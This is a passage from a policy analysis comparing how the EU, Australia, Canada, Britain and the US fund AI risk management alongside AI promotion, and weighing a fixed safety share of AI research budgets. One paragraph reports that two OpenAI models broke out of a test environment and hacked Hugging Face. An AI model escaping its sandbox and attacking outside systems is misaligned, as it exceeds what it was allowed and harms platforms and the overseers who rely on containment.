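The EU's funding to promote AI is large. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has long aimed to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. In 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada put the budget of the EU's supercomputing partnership at €7 billion and cited it as a reason for Canada to spend more. In November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for building and running AI models.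 They would cost about €30 billion, and the Commission expects private investors to provide much of that.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate digital laws, called this "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) and wanted more than 200 people working on the Act within a year.

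By 2026 the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a Polish member of the European Parliament had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be part of an earlier plan to hire 53, reported in MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, so adding the two numbers could count some jobs twice.

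A rough calculation gives a sense of the cost. Suppose the office now has 178 staff and each costs €150,000 a year:

178 × €150,000 = €26.7 million a year

That amount is less than 0.1% of the gigafactory plan and excludes computing, outside contractors, and the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act in 27 countries.

Since August 2, 2026, these few people have had powers that the British and American institutes lack. They can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or about 22 years of the staff costs estimated above. The threat of such a fine can make a company spend heavily on safety at almost no cost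 to taxpayers.

But the threat works only if the office can find violations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and says there are even fewer independent experts qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The office's safety unit has about 40 people, and a developer can hire that many lawyers for one case. The article cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

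In a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposed giving the AI Office oversight of many more AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. From 2028, the office would also run an EU-wide scheme for trying out AI products under supervision, according to the Council of the EU.

The same amendments postponed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" AI, which apply, for example, to public bodies that use AI to decide who gets a benefit. The Commission had proposed a delay from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The postponement gave public bodies that hadn't budgeted for these safeguards more time, but people who depend on their decisions have to wait longer for protection. Governments can save a lot of public money by putting risk management into law, but lawmakers can postpone a legal duty as easily as they can cut a budget, and the postponement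 doesn't appear in the budget as a cut.

### Australia

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government dropped its earlier proposal for a similar law, which would have set mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It said it would keep building on "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" (quoted by IAPP). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call this "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*

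*Australia's National AI Plan to boost skills, safety & business* (Williams, 2025) reports that the plan includes A$29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute and refers to more than A$460 million for existing AI programmes. The plan also supports centres that help businesses adopt AI. The Australian Labor Party's *National AI Plan* (2025) promises a funding round to turn local research into products. The institute accounts for about 6 percent of the two main sums combined, but this compares new money with old. If the A$460 million was already committed, the institute may be one of the larger new items in the plan.

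Australia's institute belongs to the industry department, which also promotes AI. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025) says the institute will "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms", and gives its funding as the equivalent of US$19.8 million. Britain plans to spend about four times that on its own institute every year. The Australian institute was due to open in early 2026, and by June Canada had listed it as a partner in work on testing methods.

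The law firm Gadens (2025) thought the institute and the plan pointed to "stricter, although more remote and technical, oversight". Stricter oversight seems unlikely, because the government had just dropped the only binding requirements it was considering. Mandatory guardrails would have required companies to pay for testing. Instead, a small public institute will do some of it and pass its findings to regulators that have many other duties.

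Existing law can be enough if someone enforces it. But Robodebt showed that officials can ignore legal warnings for years, and an institute that only shares information can't prevent that.

### Who should control the risk money?

Governments can make one body responsible for both AI adoption and risk management, divide the two between separate bodies, or set up a regulator with legal powers alongside the body that promotes AI.

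Australia's industry department and Britain's DSIT each fund AI adoption and manage its risks, although both keep their testers in a separate unit. Combining the two jobs in one department is quick and cheap. Testers also hear early about what their colleagues plan to buy or subsidise, and a single minister can delay a launch until testing is finished. But the same minister can also take the testers' money when a computing project runs over budget. The larger problem, which Canada has with Cohere, is that a department has to look for faults in a product whose success it wants to announce.

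When separate bodies promote AI and manage its risks, the promoter can't simply take the risk managers' money if it runs short. Canada partly works this way inside government. The new C$1 billion fund belongs to Digital Transformation Canada, an organisation set up to spread technology through the public service, while the safety institute belongs to the industry department. This separation protects the institute's independence but gives no one a reason to heed its findings. The institute has no evident power over what the fund buys, so another department could install an AI agent even if the institute had published a study showing it was unreliable.

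A regulator can compel compliance, which is why Canada wants its new commission to issue binding orders. But a regulator takes longer to create and depends on a legislature that may reject or postpone the law. It also needs staff who understand the technology as well as the companies do, and that expertise is the hardest thing for a government to pay for.

The EU doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Its AI Office is a regulator, but it must also encourage AI innovation in Europe, and it belongs to the part of the Commission that is promoting the gigafactories. Only some of its more than 140 staff work on enforcement. If a fine would hurt a European developer that the Commission hopes will use a gigafactory, the office will have the same conflict as Canada's industry department, though it has much stronger powers.

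For major AI risks, legal power probably matters more than separation from the bodies that promote AI. The British institute has found serious flaws in models despite belonging to a department that promotes AI, but it can't make companies show it a model or fix the flaws it finds. For risks from government agencies' own use of AI, separation matters more, because an agency that buys a tool would be embarrassed if it failed. None of this has been tested much. The EU's enforcement powers are four months old, Canada's commission doesn't exist yet, and the four governments differ in too many other ways to credit any result to design alone.

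### Risk money as a share of each package

| Package | Total | Risk money | Share | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2024 | C$2,405 million | C$55 million | 2.3% | C$5 million was for enforcing a law that never passed |
| Canada, June 2026 strategy | C$2,300 million | C$50 million | 2.2% | Leaves out certification and standards, which have no published sums |
| Canada, November 2026 budget, three digital items | C$1,198 million | C$176 million | Up to 14.7% | The regulator also covers privacy and social media |
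| UK, 2025 Spending Review | £2,000 million | £240 million | 12% | Counts only the AI Security Institute |
| EU, gigafactories and AI Office | About €30 billion | About €27 million a year | Well under 1% | Staff cost is a rough estimate, and much of the €30 billion is private |
| Australia, December 2025 | A$490 million | A$30 million | 6.1% | Compares a new institute with existing programmes |

These shares can't be used to rank the governments because they cover different periods and include different kinds of spending. The British figure covers four years and Canada's first funding for its safety institute covers five, while a computing centre may use its whole budget in two or three. Leaving out the C$2 billion for computing raises the risk share of Canada's 2024 package from 2.3 to 13.6 percent, although the safety institute's funding is unchanged. The risk share of the proposed $300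 million in the US could have been anywhere from zero to about a third, because the proposal didn't require a particular split.

Spending per person avoids the problem with the totals. Britain's £60 million a year is about 87 pence per resident. Canada's original C$10 million a year is about 24 Canadian cents, or roughly 13 pence. If Canada spreads its extra C$50 million over five years, its spending doubles to about 26 pence per resident, still less than a third of the British figure. Canada does look like a low spender on this measure, a conclusion the 2.3 percent alone couldn't support.

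A low share does not necessarily mean that a government is neglecting AI risks. Chips cost far more than testers, and a government that buys twice as many chips doesn't need twice as many people to test a model. A country can also use another country's research, as Canada does through its partnership with Britain, though a government that relies only on others' research will have few experts of its own when it has to judge a model quickly. In the EU, companies pay for risk management. Safeguards for a particular tool may also be included in an adoption budget. For example, Canada's figures would include the hypothetical benefits agency's testing and appeals in the C$1 billion for technology.

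A low share of funding for risk management can also mean that a government is doing little of it. To find out, a legislator could ask how many people check high-risk tools in each department, or how many of the most advanced models the safety institute tested last year. Canada's industry department already publishes the number of research projects its institute has started, so it could publish these figures as well.

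## Should a fixed share of public AI money go to safety?

Under a fixed share, a government would have to spend a set percentage of its AI money on safety. The best-known proposal is to spend at least a third of research budgets this way. The United States has had a similar 5 percent rule for the ethics of genetics since 1993, and it has outlasted several governments. A rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because funders don't agree on which AI research counts as safety research.

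### The one-third proposal

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and their co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

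Supporters of a fixed share cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They argue that more computing power makes models more capable but won't by itself make them honest or predictable. They expect extra research to help because so few people have worked on these problems, though they admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

Their broad definition of safety research covers supervising models that give false but convincing answers, working out how models reach their answers, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending against AI-enabled attacks. It also covers reducing bias, so a grant to make hiring software fairer could count towards the one-third share, as could one to stop models from helping to build weapons.

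Bengio and colleagues describe the one-third share as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable. They didn't calculate it from an estimate of what the work would cost, so it is better read as a statement of priorities. It also applies only to research budgets, so a government could meet it in full while its benefits agency bought a screening tool without funding a desk to handle appeals.

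### Later proposals and bills

AI companies often measure their research in computing power instead of money. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The company disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

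In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed legally requiring AI companies to devote perhaps 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. The government would raise the minimum to about 25 percent once the rule seemed to work. The group chose a low starting point so that little would go wrong even if companies used all of that 5 percent to make their models more capable.

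Gan, an economist, built a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research to make its AI more capable. Committing to a constant safety share has little downside in this model, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes the AI more capable. In the main scenario, the company should also give safety research more computing power relative to customers early on, because early knowledge lowers the risk in every later month. This conflicts with a slow start at 5 percent, but the AI Futures Project wants time to find out whether auditors can enforce the rule, which Gan's model leaves out.

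Members of Congress have mostly proposed fixed dollar amounts. In April 2026, Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which would authorize $10 million for CAISI in 2027 and require a yearly report on its budget. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions for explaining how AI models work and making them harder to attack. The bill would provide $10 million for 2026 to 2030, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3336*.

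In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Americans for Responsible Innovation then urged Congress, in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, to pass the prize bill as a first step. The group argues that AI companies have neither the incentive nor the ability to do enough of this research alone. A third bill would create grants for building safer models, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*.

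None of these bills reserves a share for safety. One 2026 bill would reserve a share of AI money for a group of recipients, giving historically Black colleges and universities at least 10 percent of the awards for National AI Research Institutes, according to PolicyRisk. An auditor could easily check that share because an existing law defines these colleges, whereas no law defines a safety project.

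### The genome project's 5 percent

In October 1988, James Watson, the new head of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The share was 3 percent at first and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main US partner, contributed 3 percent of its genome budget after Senator Al Gore pressed it to. In 1993, Congress required the NIH program to spend "not less than 5 percent" on this research, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

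The yearly sum grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), published by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which now runs the programme. The 5 percent applies to the money NHGRI gives outside researchers. Between 2018 and 2021 the share never exceeded 5.4 percent, so the legal minimum has also worked almost as a maximum.

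The money has paid for research on genetic privacy, on discrimination by employers and insurers, and on how doctors should introduce new tests. It has also trained researchers and supported university centres. Dolan and colleagues write that there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies before the programme began, so the programme helped to create the field.

Early reviewers doubted that any of this would reach policymakers. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant, argued that the programme's basic flaw was having no authority over policy and no clear route for passing on its findings. A House committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1992.

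The programme's work on cystic fibrosis shows the problem. Scientists had found the gene responsible, and doctors needed to know whether to offer everyone a carrier test. The programme's advisers held a workshop in September 1990, the institute invited research proposals in April 1991, and eight institutions started work in 1992. That August, Congress's technology advisers published a report on the policy choices. By early 1993, the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and most of the debate was over. Hanna expected the studies to help doctors but to add little to policy.

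The people in charge of the genome project also controlled its critics' budget. In 1996, the lawyer Lori Andrews resigned as head of the programme's advisory group, complaining that Francis Collins, Watson's successor, had interfered. Collins had vetoed the group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews later reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have some limits. After an outside review that year, the remaining members resigned and the institute replaced the group with advisers who had a narrower role.

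The programme still had some influence on policy. Dolan and colleagues say this field of research contributed to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural DNA. It also improved the consent forms that patients sign before genetic studies. These authors work in the field, and Dolan's centre has received money from the programme, so they may overstate its influence. Even if they are right, the discrimination law came 18 years after the first grants.

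An AI programme this slow would produce many of its findings after the models it studied were obsolete. Dolan and colleagues don't think researchers should have to show a direct effect on policy, but they want funders to say who is responsible for turning findings into policy. For AI, CAISI could take on that role, and it could build new research methods into its own tests without waiting for a law.

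### Nanotechnology and the problem of labels

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on extremely small materials, didn't set aside a fixed share for safety, but it asked agencies to report their research on environmental, health and safety risks separately. For 2006, they reported $37.7 million for this research, about 3 percent of the initiative's total.

GAO examined the 119 projects behind that figure. In 2008 it reported that 22 of them, which received about a fifth of the money, weren't mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of those 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect dangerous substances.

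The agencies could have made this mistake honestly, because cleaning up pollution does protect the environment, but it doesn't show whether the new materials are poisonous. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI. A hurried budget officer might well count the Genesis Mission's plan to detect biological threats as AI safety, although it doesn't make any AI model less dangerous.

Relabelling was a smaller risk for the genome programme because a study of insurance discrimination is clearly different from gene sequencing. AI safety research is often much closer to ordinary AI research. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

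### What official figures leave out

NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, publishes the main official figures for AI research outside defence. Agencies requested $3,316.1 million for 2025, so the two best-known shares would be:

5 percent × $3,316.1 million = $166 million

One-third × $3,316.1 million = $1,105 million

These sums are probably a little high. Congress provided $2,977.5 million for 2024 and then extended that year's budgets through 2025. Five percent of the 2024 total would be $149 million, and a third would be $993 million. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government "invested" roughly $3.3 billion in 2025, but that figure matches what agencies requested. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), which wants more federal AI research, complains that the government has no standard, timely way of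 reporting what Congress actually provides. Anyone enforcing a percentage would first have to settle which total to use.

The official tables can't show how much goes to safety because NITRD sorts research by technical field. The tables have columns for AI, robots, data and cybersecurity, among others, but none for safety. Research on how attackers could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals goes in the AI column, along with research on improving image recognition. About 41 percent of the 2025 request is outside the AI column because agencies put projects that only partly concern AI under other fields.

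The best available estimate covers only the computer science directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* took a random sample of 100 awards from each year between 2018 and 2022 and used their titles and summaries to sort the AI grants by purpose. It estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money went to grants mainly for "trustworthy AI", with no clear trend over the five years. About 6 percent was for making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and 2 percent for explaining their decisions. The rest of the trustworthy AI money was for fairness and privacy.

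They warn that the sorting relied on personal judgement. The samples were also small, and many of the awards turned out not to be about AI, so a category with 2 percent of the money might contain only one or two grants a year.

The table shows how much of the $3,316 million would count as safety spending under different definitions of safety. The dollar figures based on NSF data assume that every agency spends its AI money as NSF does.

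| What counts as safety research | Share | Amount | Would it meet a 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI | 2.5% | $83 million | No |
| The two clearest AI risk items in the 2025 request | 2.6% | $87 million | No |
| NSF grants on reliability and explanation | 8% | $265 million | Yes |
| All NSF grants mainly on trustworthy AI | 10–15% | $332–497 million | Yes |
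| All NSF grants at least partly on trustworthy AI | 18% | $597 million | Yes |

The larger proposed shares are probably too high, because NIH had about half of the AI research money that the White House listed for 2025, and its researchers mostly use AI to study disease. But a 5 percent rule might not increase funding for safety research at all if it defined safety broadly. With a narrow definition, the government would have to nearly double its safety spending to comply, and current spending isn't close to a third under any of the definitions.

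### The case for a fixed share

The strongest evidence for a fixed share is how long the genome rule has lasted. NIH's 5 percent share stayed in place under five presidents, while Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The 1993 law didn't cover the Department of Energy's 3 percent share, and the department eventually closed its ethics programme. Its part in the genome project had also shrunk by then, so the lack of a law may not be the whole reason.

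With a fixed share, safety funding also grows when the government spends more on AI. In 2021, a national commission on AI and security recommended raising federal AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year by 2026. If Congress had done so, a 5 percent share would have provided $1.6 billion a year for safety without a separate vote.

But a fixed share also provides less money when research budgets are cut. Federal AI research funding dropped from $3,121.9 million in 2023 to $2,977.5 million in 2024. A safety fund set at 5 percent of that funding would have lost about $7 million, even though the risks from AI presumably didn't fall that year.

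A deeper problem is that the public research budget is a poor measure of the danger. The most capable models come from private companies, and CSIS puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. A third of the federal AI research budget would be about 1 percent of that. The right amount to spend on safety depends on how large the risk is and how far money can reduce it, as in Jones's calculation. Neither has much to do with how much the government spends on other AI research, such as NIH grants for reading medical scans.

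Requiring each agency to meet the share separately could put safety money in agencies with little use for it. NIH, which has $1.6 billion for AI, would owe $533 million under a one-third rule, although it has little reason to employ people who study whether chatbots deceive their users. Congress could instead set one share for the whole government and give the money to agencies with the right expertise, such as NSF and NIST, though NIH would probably resist paying for work done elsewhere.

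### Could funders police the label?

Supporters also say that a percentage is easy to check, but the result depends on which programmes count as safety. In the White House's list of AI research for 2025, the two items that plainly concern AI risks make up 2.8 percent of the money. Counting the $310 million military programme on "trustworthy technology" as well would raise the share to 12.9 percent. An administration could therefore meet a 5 percent target by reclassifying that programme, without funding any new projects.

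The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. It would instead require companies to publish the results, and most of the code, from work done with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

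This is a clever rule for companies, but it wouldn't work for public grants, because university researchers want to publish their work whether it makes AI safer or more powerful. Public funders would need something closer to the Federation of American Scientists' method. Independent reviewers would read a random sample of grants each year and count only those whose main purpose is safety. They should see full applications, because a researcher who knows about the quota can easily put "safety" in a summary.

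Another objection is that there aren't enough good safety projects. Britain's Alignment Project has a fund of £27 million (about $36 million), and a third of the federal AI research budget would pay for about 30 such funds every year. If officials had to spend that much at once, they would probably approve weak proposals or relabel existing projects as safety work. But funding also attracts researchers. The genome programme started with $1.57 million and almost no experts, and a field grew around it.

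These objections are much more serious for a one-third share than for 5 percent. A legal minimum of 5 percent, with a narrow definition and outside checks, would require about $79 million a year more than the two clearest items in the 2025 request. That seems well within what the field could use. Congress could raise the share later if reviewers were turning away good proposals. It has less reason to start at a third, since nobody has shown that a third is the right share or that there is enough good work to fund.

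### Fixed sums, matching and conditions

A fixed sum suits an organisation with a clear job. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress repeated its call for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a figure Congress can compare with the staff and computing power CAISI needs. If CAISI instead received a percentage of the research budget, its funding would rise and fall with other spending, such as NIH's purchases of AI for cancer studies. But inflation erodes a fixed sum. At 3 percent inflation, $84 million would buy only as much testing after five years as about $72 million buys now.

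Congress could instead tie the money to the level of risk. Bengio and colleagues want stricter regulation to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and funding could work the same way. If an agreed test showed that a model could help make biological weapons, for example, extra money for defences would become available without a new vote. This would respond to danger better than a fixed percentage, but officials who didn't want to spend the money would have a reason to dispute the test result.

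A matching rule would require an agency to set aside a fixed amount for safeguards for every dollar it spent on adoption. At 10 cents per dollar, the invented benefits agency, which spends $2 million on adopting its screening tool, would have to set aside $200,000. That would cover testing and half the staff training, with nothing left for monitoring or appeals. An agency that spent $2 million on software for meeting notes would have to set aside the same amount, though the tool hardly needs safeguards. The rate would have to vary with the risk, and agencies would then argue about how risky their tools are.

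NSF could build safety into ordinary AI grants at very little cost. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking every applicant to explain how their project would make AI more trustworthy, and telling reviewers to favour projects that would. Some applicants would think harder about the risks, but many would probably just learn to write a convincing answer.

For agencies' own tools, releasing adoption money only after the safeguards have funding makes more sense than setting a fixed share. OMB declined in 2024 to make agencies prove they had dedicated money for managing AI risks, but Congress could impose a narrower condition in a spending law. It could, for example, withhold the benefits agency's $1 million for licences until the agency had assigned staff to monitoring and appeals. Spending on safeguards would then depend on what the tool needs, and nobody would have to decide whether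 data cleaning counts as safety.

Someone outside the agency would have to check the staffing every year, not just at launch. The condition could also delay a useful service. If the agency's money expires at the end of the fiscal year, the agency might lose that money while waiting for approval. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency keep the money for a second year.

Conditions on subsidies could also help with major AI risks when the recipients are the companies that build the models. Canada, for example, could require recipients of its new computing subsidy to let its safety institute test their most capable models before release, which the institute can't currently demand.
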